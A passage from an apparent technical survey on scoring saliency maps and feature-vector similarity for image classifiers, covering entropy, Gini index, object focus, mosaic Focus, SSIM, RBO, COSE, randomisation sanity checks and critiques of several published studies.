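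Full-resolution maps therefore tend to have ratios close to 1. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) found average ratios between 0.986 and 0.991 for all five image encoders they compared, and clear differences appeared only after they pooled the maps to coarser grids. Small differences near 1 can still be meaningful, because on a 224 by 224 map a ratio of 0.99 corresponds to an effective area of 90% of the image, and a ratio of 0.90 to only 34%.

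Negative values must also be converted, because shares cannot be negative. For a map with values 5, 1, −2 and −2, clipping the negative values to zero gives an effective area of 1.6 cells, taking absolute values gives 3.4, and subtracting the minimum gives 1.8. Absolute values measure how widely the classifier responds in either direction, while clipping keeps only the evidence for the class. If a map has no positive values, its entropy is undefined after clipping because each share is zero divided by zero.

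A reader can compare two published entropies only if both studies prepared their maps in the same way. The following recipe removes most of the differences:

1. Start from the raw map, without subtracting the minimum. Set negative values to zero, and report how many maps this leaves empty.
2. Average the map down to a grid that every classifier in the comparison can supply. For a ResNet-50 with a 7 by 7 grid and a transformer with a 14 by 14 grid, that means merging the transformer's cells in blocks of four.
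3. Compute the entropy with a stated logarithm, and divide it by the logarithm of the number of cells in the common grid.
4. Report the grid and the spread over images along with the mean.

Averaging each block of a saliency map preserves each region's share of the total saliency, whereas taking each block's maximum does not. Averaging also recovers the original grid exactly if the software enlarged the map by repeating each value across a block, but not if it interpolated between values.

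### The Gini index and other sparsity scores

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, can also measure how unequally a map spreads its heat. With the values sorted from smallest to largest, $v_{(1)} \le \dots \le v_{(N)}$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N} (2i - N - 1)\, v_{(i)}}{N \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_{(i)}}$$

The Gini index is 0 for an even map and $(N-1)/N$ for a map with all its heat in one cell. Higher values mean a more concentrated map, the opposite of entropy. For the values 1, 1, 1 and 7, the index is $(-3 - 1 + 1 + 21)/40 = 0.45$. Subtracting the minimum from each value raises it to 0.75, the highest possible for four cells. Enlarging each cell of the original map into a block of equal pixels leaves the index at 0.45, which is an advantage over the entropy ratio.

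Entropy and the Gini index can rank the same maps differently. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, computed both for six saliency methods on six networks. Most of these methods score each pixel by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On ResNet-101, Guided Integrated Gradients had the highest entropy of the six, meaning the most spread-out maps, but also the second-highest Gini index, meaning the second most concentrated. Part of the conflict may again come from how the maps were prepared, because Myana, Jha and Wu computed entropy on a greyscale rendering of each map and the Gini index on a different visualisation.

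People also use "entropy" for the entropy of a map's histogram, which is computed from the fraction of pixels at each grey level instead of each pixel's share of the heat. Maps with the values 7, 1, 1, 1 and 7, 7, 7, 1 have the same histogram entropy, 0.81 bits, because in both maps three cells share one value and the fourth has another. Their effective areas are 2.6 and 3.4 cells. Histogram entropy and the entropy of the heat shares are both Shannon entropies in bits or nats, so readers can't tell which one a paper means by "the entropy of the saliency map" unless it gives a formula.

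Myana and colleagues also measured the JPEG file size of each map, reasoning that a simple map compresses well. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes effective complexity, the smallest number of important features that one can keep while the model's expected loss stays within a chosen tolerance. Computing it requires running the classifier again, but it measures how much of the input the classifier needs, whereas the other scores describe only the saliency map.

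### Location

Entropy and the Gini index depend only on the values in a map, so randomly shuffling the cells changes neither. A map concentrated on a cat's face and one equally concentrated on the wall behind it get the same score.

In the results of Myana and colleagues, the maps of Important Direction Gradient Integration, another path method, had the second-lowest entropy on all six networks and the highest Gini index on five, but they matched the objects' outlines worst of the six methods. Their heat was in a few isolated pixels with very large gradients. Myana and colleagues were promoting their own method, which had the lowest entropy and the best match, but the rival's poor match doesn't depend on that.

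*Semiotic Aggregation in Deep Learning* (2021) points out that ordinary entropy treats pixels as independent, and instead measures the entropy of neighbouring pixels together in Grad-CAM maps. This spatial entropy can separate a smooth patch from scattered specks, but it doesn't show whether the patch is on the object or the background.

Both kinds of entropy also depend on the size of the object. If the heat is spread evenly over the object and is zero elsewhere, a cat filling 20 of 49 cells gives an entropy ratio of 0.77, and a ball filling two cells gives 0.18. Close-up photos will therefore have a higher average entropy than distant shots, even if the classifier uses only the object in both. Comparing each altered image with its own clean version mostly avoids this problem, unless the alteration crops or zooms.

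### Object focus

Object focus measures location directly. Let $O$ be the set of cells or pixels inside the object's outline:

$$F_{obj} = \frac{\sum_{i \in O} \max(0, s_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, s_i)}$$

For the map with values 7, 1, 1 and 1, object focus is 0.7 if the object occupies only the cell with value 7 and 0.1 if it occupies only one of the others. Computing it requires an outline of the object, drawn by hand or by a segmentation model. A bounding box takes less work but counts the background in its corners as object. The pointing game, an older and coarser test, also needs an outline, but checks only whether the map's highest value falls on the object.

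A map with equal heat everywhere has an object focus equal to the object's share of the image, so raw scores favour large objects. An even map scores 0.1 for an object that fills 10% of the image and 0.6 for one that fills 60%. If the small object gets 40% of the heat and the large one gets 75%, the large one has the higher object focus, but the small one has four times the heat it would get from an even map, compared with 1.25 times for the large one. Reporting this ratio next to the raw share makes images with objects of different sizes easier to compare.

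Small objects are at a further disadvantage in coarse maps. If a 16 by 16 pixel object lies inside one 32 by 32 cell of a ResNet-50 map enlarged blockwise, it can have at most a quarter of that cell's heat. Its object focus therefore can't exceed 0.25, even when the map highlights only that cell.

The most serious objection to object focus is that the object may not be the only relevant part of an image. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) make this point in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, adding that a map highlighting the background may describe the classifier accurately. Water, for example, is good evidence for a boat. If the boat is blurred but the sea is still recognisable, a classifier that relies more on the sea may keep its accuracy, but its object focus will fall as if it had become less robust. Conversely, a classifier that keeps all its heat on the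 blurred boat will have a high score even if it now misclassifies the image.

### The mosaic Focus score

Arias-Duart and colleagues designed their Focus score to avoid outlines. They build a mosaic of four images in a two by two grid, of which two show the target class and two show other classes, in random positions. They then compute a saliency map of the whole mosaic for the target class and measure the share of positive heat on the two target images:

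$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(\text{target image 1}) + R(\text{target image 2})}{R(\text{whole mosaic})}$$

$R$ is the sum of positive saliency over a region. A map that doesn't depend on the class scores 0.5 on average, since the target images fill half of the mosaic. The score doesn't depend on where in the target images the saliency falls, so a classifier can use the sea as evidence for a boat without lowering its score. Object size also matters much less, because the regions have a fixed size.

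They tested the score on Grad-CAM maps of VGG-16, using 2,812 mosaics of dogs and cats with "cat" as the target. The mean Focus was 0.94 for the trained network and 0.49 for one with random weights. Randomising only the top layer lowered it to about 0.5. This is good evidence that the score depends on what the classifier has learned, not just on the bright or central parts of the picture.

Across three architectures and four datasets, Grad-CAM's mean Focus was between 0.79 and 0.97, while that of SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, was mostly near 0.5. More accurate networks tended to have a higher Focus, with exceptions. On ImageNet, ResNet-18 had a higher Grad-CAM Focus than VGG-16 (0.88 against 0.84) but lower accuracy (60.7% against 63.5%). So a difference in Focus between two classifiers may come from their architectures.

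Focus also penalises some correct maps. In one mosaic with "peacock" as the target, the map highlighted the heads of iguanas and scored 0.49. The round shield on an iguana's jowl resembles the eyespots on a peacock's feathers, so the classifier probably did use it as evidence for "peacock". Arias-Duart and colleagues use such failures to look for biases in a classifier, which seems more useful than ranking classifiers by small differences in score.

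A mosaic is a less natural picture than the images it combines, so the classifier may respond to it differently than to an ordinary picture, and a saliency map of the mosaic explains only that response. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) used mosaics of tabby cats and sports cars, and ResNet-50's top class was one of these two for only 44.5% of them. Some of the other answers may have been closely related classes, such as a different kind of cat.

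### How reliable the scores are

In a FAccT paper, Fresz and colleagues borrowed a method from psychological testing, where a test can't be valid unless it is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. They treated each mosaic as a rater that ranks saliency methods by their Focus score, which they call precision, and used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the raters agreed. An alpha of 1 means that every mosaic gives the same ranking, and an alpha near 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance.

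| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabby cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Reliability thus depended on the network and on how different the classes looked. The ranking of methods also changed between networks. LIME, which hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses, had the best mean precision on ImageNet for ResNet-50 but the fifth best for VGG-11.

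Fresz and colleagues checked whether the saliency methods agree on which images are hard to explain. On the cat and car mosaics, most correlations between methods were close to zero, and the highest was 0.54. A low Focus on one image may therefore reflect the saliency method more than the image or the classifier. A study that finds falling Focus under noise should repeat the measurement with a second method. Scores also varied widely between images, so averages over a few images are unreliable.

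They recommend using more than one score, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. In an extreme case, a method that puts all its heat on one pixel in a target image gets perfect Focus and zero entropy, yet its map explains almost nothing.

Alpha in this study measures agreement about saliency methods for a fixed classifier. Fresz and colleagues did not measure agreement about classifiers for a fixed method, which a robustness claim requires. Neither they nor Arias-Duart and colleagues tested Score-CAM.

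### What a public robustness toolkit computes

NRTK is an open-source toolkit for testing models on altered images. Its documentation includes a notebook, *Exploring the Effects of Perturbations on Saliency Map Generation*, that blurs two CIFAR-10 test images, a cat and a ship, at three strengths. The classifier is a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The saliency method covers small patches with grey and records how the score for the true class changes, so the maps contain both positive and negative values.

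The code defines three entropies, all in bits. One uses only the positive values, one uses only the negative values, and one uses the full map after subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range. The third works badly for maps with both signs, because the rescaling gives positive weight to cells with zero saliency. Suppose a 32 by 32 map has one cell at 1, one at −1 and zeros elsewhere. After the rescaling, the zeros become 0.5 and the entropy is 9.998 bits out of a possible 10, although the positive part alone has an entropy of 0. According to the notebook, the entropy of the full map barely changes as the blur gets stronger because positive and negative saliency are "fighting" each other. The rescaling may be a simpler explanation.

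A function in the notebook computes the entropies but doesn't return them, and every entropy entry in the published tables is "nan" (not a number). The text describes entropy rising and then falling as blur increases, but no printed number supports this.

Two other measures in the notebook did produce numbers, and both compare each blurred image's map with the clean image's map. For the ship, the correlation between the two maps fell from 0.50 to 0.36 to 0.05 as the blur window grew from 3 to 5 to 7 pixels. For the cat, it was close to zero at every strength. The sum of squared differences, scaled by the size of the two maps, was 1.12, 0.85 and 2.96 for the ship at those window sizes, and 2.57, 2.14 and 3.11 for the cat. By this measure, both images' maps were closer to the original at 5 pixels than at 3, although according to the text the maps become steadily less like the original as the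 blur gets worse.

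## Comparing two saliency maps: altered images and altered models

Saliency entropy and object focus each describe a single map. To see whether noise shifts the salient regions, researchers also score the similarity between the clean and altered images' maps. The same scores can compare the maps that two networks produce for one image, which helps show whether a saliency method depends on what a network has learned.

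### Five similarity scores

Let $P_i$ and $Q_i$ be the heat in cell $i$ of two maps of the same size. Pearson correlation measures whether the cells that are hotter than average in one map are also hotter than average in the other:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)(Q_i - \bar Q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (P_i - \bar P)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (Q_i - \bar Q)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation is 1 for maps with the same pattern, even if one is fainter, and about 0 for unrelated maps. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the cells' ranks, so it ignores how much hotter one cell is than another. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ hottest cells that the two maps have in common.

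The structural similarity index, or SSIM, comes from research on image quality. Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, use it in this form:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_P\mu_Q + C_1)(2\sigma_{PQ} + C_2)}{(\mu_P^2 + \mu_Q^2 + C_1)(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_Q^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a map's mean, $\sigma^2$ is its variance, and $\sigma_{PQ}$ is the covariance of the two maps. The constants $C_1 = 0.01$ and $C_2 = 0.03$ keep the denominator away from zero.

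Rank-biased overlap, or RBO, compares two rankings and gives the top places more weight. Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, split each image into regions, rank the regions by their average heat, and compute

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty} p^{d-1}\,\frac{|P_{1:d} \cap Q_{1:d}|}{d}$$

where $P_{1:d}$ is the set of the $d$ hottest regions and $p = 0.9$. If the sum stops after $n$ regions, two identical rankings score only $1 - 0.9^n$, which is 0.65 for ten regions. Dividing by that maximum makes images with different numbers of regions comparable.

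The table compares three altered maps to a clean map with the values 10, 3, 2, 1, 0. The SSIM calculation divides the values by 10 and uses the whole map as one window.

| Score | Peak kept, rest reversed (10, 0, 1, 2, 3) | Top two swapped (3, 10, 2, 1, 0) | All heat halved (5, 1.5, 1, 0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.84 | 0.22 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| SSIM | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
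| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-2 overlap | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| RBO ÷ maximum | 0.71 | 0.76 | 1 |

Pearson and Spearman correlations give opposite results for the first two altered maps. When the peak stays in place and the cold cells change order, Pearson is high and Spearman is zero, because Spearman weights the order of cold cells as heavily as the order of hot ones. Most cells in a concentrated map are cold, so a low Spearman correlation may only reflect background noise. SSIM is the only score in the table that changes when every cell's value is halved, and dividing each map by its own maximum would remove that difference.

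SSIM also favours concentrated maps. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results, and a window that is blank in both maps scores 1. Suppose two 7 by 7 maps each have a single hot cell, in different places. After enlargement, about 47 of every 49 windows are blank in both maps, so the SSIM is roughly 0.95 even though the hot areas don't overlap. A classifier with more concentrated maps can therefore appear to have more stable maps.

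The choice of score matters most for a single image or a small difference between classifiers, and less for averages over many images. Daroya and colleagues found similar results when they replaced SSIM with Pearson correlation, and Sarkar and colleagues got nearly the same order of saliency methods from RBO and two other rank-based scores.

### Lining up the maps

Changing the brightness leaves every object in place, so a stable map should not change. Tětková and Hansen, in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, call such alterations invariant, and call rotation, translation and scaling equivariant, because the highlighted region should move with the object. To compare maps after a flip, one flips either the clean image's map or the altered image's map so that the two line up. Otherwise, the score compares different parts of the photo.

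Rotations, shifts and crops also push part of the scene out of the frame. Tětková and Hansen compared only the area present in both images and left out the black padding that fills the rest.

Coarse saliency maps don't line up perfectly even after the shift or crop is undone. A shift of 16 pixels is half a grid cell in the last layer of ResNet-50, so the heat spreads over the cells differently even if the classifier uses the same part of the object. A crop that doubles the object's size gives a map with twice as much detail on the object. Testing shifts of 32 pixels, which move the heat by one whole cell, would help separate the effect of the grid from a real change in the evidence.

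Both maps should also explain the same class, even if the alteration changes the prediction. Dorneles, Garcia and Carbonera (2025), in *An Approach Based on Class Activation Maps*, instead explained each network's own prediction because they wanted to study the decisions the networks made. They acknowledge that using one class throughout would make the comparison simpler. When noise changes "cat" to "fox", a map for each class can show whether the classifier now uses different evidence or links the same evidence to a different class.

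### Four combinations of map and prediction

A stable map is weak evidence of robustness because the map and the prediction can change independently.

| | Prediction holds | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Map stable** | The classifier probably uses the same evidence, or the saliency method responds to little besides the image | The classifier interprets the same region differently, or the method misses the change |
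| **Map moves** | The classifier has other evidence for the same answer, or the map is noisy | The alteration has probably drawn the classifier to other evidence |

If the saliency map changes but the prediction doesn't, that doesn't count against robustness. When fog hides a bird's head and the classifier recognises the bird from its wings instead, the map should shift to the wings. A stable map with a changed prediction is more dangerous to overlook. Blur may lead the classifier to mistake a cat's face for a fox's while the map stays on the face, and a study that reports only map similarity would count this image as a success.

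Counting images by whether the map and the prediction each changed shows whether the map adds any information. Suppose noise leaves the prediction unchanged on 80 of 100 images, and the map is stable on 50 of those 80 and on 15 of the other 20. The prediction then changes on 15 of the 65 images with stable maps (23%), but on only 5 of the 35 images whose maps changed (14%). Reporting only that 65% of the maps were stable would leave out that predictions changed more often when the map was stable.

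### How stable maps are under altered images

Tětková and Hansen measured whether saliency maps change more than predictions when an image is altered. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and altered 500 images, then kept the 391 that the network had classified correctly. For each alteration, they chose a range wide enough that one end lowered the probability of the correct class by at least 10% on average. They plotted that probability and the Pearson correlation between the clean and altered maps across the range, and shifted both curves to equal 1 at the clean image. They then divided the area under the correlation curve by the area under the probability curve. A ratio below 1 means the map changed more than the probability.

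| Saliency method | Brightness | Hue | Rotation | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.92 | 1.05 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the class score among the inputs of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. The table shows one of the three variants tested. Guided Backpropagation is a gradient method that sets negative values to zero during the backward pass. All these numbers come from one network and one set of images, so the gap between 0.13 and 0.82 under rotation comes entirely from the saliency method. Training with stronger augmentation made almost no difference to how stable the maps were when brightness changed.

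The ratio is hard to interpret because a fall of 0.2 in a correlation isn't equivalent to a fall of 0.2 in a probability. The ranges were also chosen so that the probability would fall only moderately. So the study provides stronger evidence for differences between saliency methods than for its claim that explanations are less robust than predictions. It also didn't include Score-CAM or any other CAM method, whose coarse maps probably change less than maps of individual pixels.

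Stability didn't guarantee faithfulness either. Tětková and Hansen blackened up to 20% of the pixels, starting with the most salient, and measured how quickly the probability fell. Guided Backpropagation produced stable maps but did poorly on this test, while layer-wise relevance propagation did well on both stability and faithfulness.

Daroya and colleagues therefore require a map to stay the same when the prediction holds and to change when it doesn't. Consistency is the average SSIM between maps when an alteration leaves the prediction unchanged. Sensitivity is the average of $1 - \text{SSIM}$ when the prediction changes, either because of an alteration or because the map comes from an earlier stage of the network's training. COSE is their harmonic mean:

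$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \times \text{consistency} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

A method that always gives the same map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its COSE is 0. If the average SSIM is $s$ whether or not the prediction changes, COSE is $2s(1-s)$, which is at most 50%. A score above 50% therefore means that the maps change with the prediction to some extent.

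Across five datasets and four architectures, each with and without labelled pretraining, Grad-CAM had the highest overall COSE, 64.7%, and the best score in 65% of the settings. BlurIG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that follows a path of blurred images, scored 63.2%, and SmoothGrad scored 57.9%. Grad-CAM did worst on a dataset of bird species, scoring 44.0% with ResNet-50. Daroya and colleagues attribute this to Grad-CAM's broad highlighted areas, which vary little between similar birds.

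COSE can penalize accurate saliency maps because it counts it as a failure of the saliency method whenever the prediction changes but the map stays the same. For example, if the classifier mistakes a blurred cat's face for a fox's, an accurate map should stay on the face, but COSE would lower its score.

Sarkar and colleagues applied similar ideas to six CAM methods under noise, blur, compression and adversarial perturbations. They define consistency as the median RBO when the prediction stays the same. They define responsiveness as how well RBO alone separates images whose prediction changed from the rest, measured by the area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance level). The final score is the product of the two. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) scored 0.419, Grad-CAM 0.374 and Eigen-CAM 0.215. Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern in the activation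 maps without using the class, and its maps barely changed even when the prediction did.

Two problems cast doubt on this ranking. A method that gives the same map every time should have a consistency of about 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, so its product should be about 0.5. That is higher than the winner's score and hard to reconcile with the 0.215 reported for Eigen-CAM, whose maps are nearly constant. The results by severity are also odd. Scores for medium and high severity are identical to three decimals for every alteration and method, and Poisson noise has different scores at low and medium severity, although the study lists no strength setting for it. The distinction between consistency and responsiveness is sound, but the numbers need an independent check.

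A background swap is a cleaner test because it keeps the object's pixels the same. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, studied classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up photographs. These classifiers can learn to rely on the surrounding skin tone, the dark corners left by a particular camera, or a ruler beside the lesion. In one test, the researchers placed 150 lesions on backgrounds of six skin tones and checked whether the decision and the saliency map changed. Retraining on images with replaced backgrounds cut background-driven errors nearly fourfold without reducing accuracy, and it made the maps more consistent across backgrounds.

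The lesion is the same in every version, so any change in the decision comes from the background or the edges of the pasted region. If the saliency method is reliable, a shift in the saliency map is useful evidence about the classifier.

Attia and Mukherjee also used map stability to decide which maps to trust. They recomputed each map after adding imperceptible noise to the image, and used the SSIM between the two maps to set how strongly to alter that training image. This screens out erratic maps, but not maps that consistently highlight an irrelevant feature. Rulers in the images dominated the maps so much that the pipeline needed a separate step to suppress them.

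### Networks with different training

Dorneles and colleagues kept the images fixed and changed the network. They trained EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 without augmentation and with each of seven augmentations, such as blur, random cropping and colour changes. They trained three networks per augmentation, each with a different random seed, and started all networks from the same weights. They then compared each augmented network's Grad-CAM maps with the unaugmented network's on the 10,000 test images.

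All seven augmentations improved accuracy by similar amounts. But the median Pearson and Spearman correlations with the unaugmented network's maps were below 0.5 for every augmentation, and many maps had negative correlations. The most salient regions overlapped less when defined as the top 5% of pixels than as the top 20%. Networks with similar accuracy can therefore have quite different saliency maps for the same image.

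It's less clear that augmentation caused these differences. The study had only one unaugmented network, so we can't tell how much the maps would differ between two unaugmented networks with different random seeds. Computing each map for the network's own predicted class also adds differences whenever two networks predict different labels.

### Randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the network much more drastically in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should look very different after that learning is removed. They tested this in two ways.

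The parameter randomisation test replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and continuing down to the input, and compares the new saliency map with the original at each stage. Another version randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others trained. The networks tested were Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

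The label randomisation test compares the saliency maps of two networks, one trained on the correct labels and the other on shuffled labels. The second network is trained until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing, because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed. Their maps barely changed however many layers were randomized. On an X-ray from a bone-age prediction task, the Guided Backpropagation maps of a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Backpropagation was also the most stable method under rotation in Tětková and Hansen's tests, so a method can produce stable maps while hardly depending on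 the classifier.

A simple network shows why a saliency map can outline an object even when the model's weights are random. Suppose the network slides one 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions covering it have a positive response. In a uniform area, all positions have the same response, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge. The gradient map therefore shows the object's outline even if the filter is random, much as an edge detector does without any training.

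The result can also depend on the similarity score. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of Inception v3 were randomized, and their Spearman correlation with the original map stayed high when computed on absolute values. When computed on signed values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Grad-CAM passed the test overall, but its SSIM with the original map remained among the highest, close to Guided Backpropagation's. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which probably raises SSIM regardless of what the network has learned.

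Adebayo and colleagues didn't test Score-CAM, but it passed a similar check by Wang and colleagues.

### What the randomisation tests do and don't establish

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) summarises a later argument by Yona and Greenfeld that a failed test may only show that, for a particular task, the network's architecture is enough to produce a plausible map. It doesn't prove that the method is insensitive to the weights in general. A handwritten digit on a black background is an extreme case. Any method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel values gives zero on the background, so its map looks like the digit whatever the weights are. On a cluttered photo, the same method's map might change clearly with the weights.

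This is a good reason to run the test on the images and network in question instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed. A map that fails there still can't be evidence about the training, because it looks the same for a trained and a random network.

Daroya and colleagues object that nobody can reliably predict how a map should change when someone overwrites part of a network by hand. They instead used checkpoints, copies of the network saved during ordinary training, and found that Grad-CAM and LIME maps became more like the maps from the final network as accuracy rose. Checkpoints are closer to what users encounter, but they are a milder test, since a method's maps could reflect progress early in training and still not distinguish two good classifiers.

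Passing also shows only that the map depends on the weights, not that the highlighted region matters. Grad-CAM passed, but in the experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a part of the image that the network could not use.

### Changing the map while the prediction stays the same

A saliency map can change a lot while the prediction stays the same. For example, a classifier's score might be the larger of two pixel values. For the image (0.51, 0.50), the score is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the saliency is on the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01, to (0.50, 0.51), leaves the score at 0.51 but moves all the saliency to the second pixel. Networks with ReLUs have many points where the gradient jumps like this, so ordinary noise can change a classifier's gradient map even when its prediction is robust to that noise.

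An attacker can search for such changes deliberately. With $L(x)$ for the saliency map of image $x$, $f$ for the predicted label and $\epsilon$ for the budget, the attack looks for

$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \text{similarity}\big(L(x),\, L(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{while } f(x+\delta) = f(x)$$

This resembles an ordinary adversarial attack, except that the attacker tries to change the map while keeping the prediction the same. Tětková and Hansen cite work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues as evidence that attackers can manipulate explanations arbitrarily. They consider instability under rotation even more concerning, because it happens without an attacker.

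Changing a model's weights can change its saliency maps on every image while leaving its outputs the same. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value. Two classifiers that apply the same function, one to the left pixel and the other to the right, give identical scores on every image, but their gradient maps highlight different pixels. Someone who controls the training could exploit this by fine-tuning the network with one loss term that keeps the outputs the same and another that moves the saliency to a chosen region.

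One weakness of Score-CAM is that its heatmap can change even when the classifier's logits don't. In a network like ResNet-50, multiplying an activation map by 100 and dividing its last-layer weights by 100 leaves every logit unchanged. The rescaled masks and the weights $\alpha_j$ don't change either, but the enlarged map counts 100 times as much in the final sum. In the earlier example with the cat on the sofa, doing this to the sofa map raises the sofa's share of the heat from 2% to 64%. Grad-CAM isn't affected, because its weight for that map falls by the same factor of 100.

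Two networks that compute the same function can differ in the scale of their activation maps, so their Score-CAM maps can differ in entropy and object focus, again without an attacker.

### Stability belongs to the method and the classifier together

Daroya and colleagues found that COSE depends strongly on which saliency method is paired with which network. On a dataset of flower species, changing the network from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt raised the COSE of Grad-CAM++ from 40.3% to 61.7% but lowered that of BlurIG from 61.1% to 58.6%, so BlurIG scored much higher than Grad-CAM++ on ResNet-50 and slightly lower on ConvNeXt. Transformers had higher average scores than convolutional networks with every saliency method, which may partly reflect how well the methods suit each architecture.

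A study that compares two classifiers by map stability should therefore use more than one saliency method, with the same target class and similarity score for both classifiers. It should also measure a floor for each classifier, which is the average similarity between its maps of unrelated photos, because smooth maps of centred objects resemble one another even when the photos are unrelated. Suppose the average correlation between clean and noisy maps is 0.8 for classifier A and 0.7 for classifier B. If the floor is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B, then A's score is only half of the way from its floor to 1, while B's is two thirds of the way.

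## Measuring how far an image's features move

A saliency map depends on the method used to draw it as well as on the classifier. The feature vector is more direct evidence because the last layer computes the logits from it. Researchers therefore also measure how much altering an image changes its feature vector, usually with cosine similarity, and treat a small change as a sign of robustness.

### The procedure

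Let $h(x)$ be the feature vector of a clean image $x$, and $h(c_s(x))$ the feature vector after corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Feature similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two, averaged over $n$ images:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} \qquad S_{c,s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(h(x_i),\, h(c_s(x_i))\big)$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

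1. Choose a layer, and switch off anything random in the network, such as dropout.
2. Run each clean image and its altered version through the network and keep both feature vectors.
3. Compute the cosine for each pair.
4. Average over the images, and record the spread as well. An average of 0.9 could mean that every image scores 0.9, or that 90% of them score 1 and the rest score 0.
5. Repeat this at every severity and plot the averages next to accuracy.

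Most studies measure the change in features at the input of the last layer. Measuring it at earlier layers too shows where it arises. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019), for example, computes a score at every layer of a small convolutional network, using the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and five random transformations of each. High similarity in an early layer is weak evidence of robustness, because later layers can amplify a small difference.

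At a convolutional layer, the cosine also depends on whether each activation map is averaged first. Suppose a map has a single active cell, and shifting the image moves the activation to the next cell. The cosine between the original and shifted maps is 0 if every cell counts as a separate feature, but 1 if each map is first averaged to one number. ResNet-50 averages its last maps before the final layer, so only the averaged version describes what that layer receives.

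### Euclidean distance and the length of the vector

The main alternative to cosine similarity is the Euclidean distance $\|u - v\|$, or its square, which the 2019 study uses. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out that if both vectors have length 1, then $1 - \cos(u,v) = \frac{1}{2}\|u-v\|^2$, so the two measures rank all pairs in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the vectors' lengths differ, because cosine ignores length.

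The length of the feature vector can affect the prediction. Suppose the "cat" logit minus the "fox" logit is $h_1 - 1.5$, where $-1.5$ is the difference between the two biases. The feature vector (2, 0) gives a difference of 0.5, so the prediction is "cat". If blur halves the vector to (1, 0), the difference is −0.5 and the prediction becomes "fox", but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is exactly 1.

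Euclidean distance would reflect this change. But it depends on the scale of the features, so a distance of 3 may be large in one network and negligible in another. Comparing networks requires dividing each distance by a typical distance in the same network, such as the one between unrelated images.

### Feature change and the margin

Feature similarity and the prediction can also disagree when the vectors have similar lengths. For example, a two-class classifier's decision might depend only on the sign of the first feature.

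| Clean features | Altered features | Cosine | First feature | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 1) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.98 | 0.1 → −0.1 | Changes |
| (1, 0) | (1, 2) | 0.45 | 1 → 1 | Holds |

The same thing happens in any classifier with a linear last layer. For the predicted class $a$ and a rival class $b$, the gap between the logits is $m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot h + b_a - b_b$. When the features change from $h$ to $h'$, the biases cancel:

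$$\Delta m = (w_a - w_b)\cdot(h' - h) = \|w_a - w_b\|\,\|h' - h\|\cos\varphi$$

Here $\varphi$ is the angle between the feature change and $w_a - w_b$, the difference of the two weight vectors. The change in the gap is the component of the feature change along $w_a - w_b$, multiplied by the length of $w_a - w_b$.

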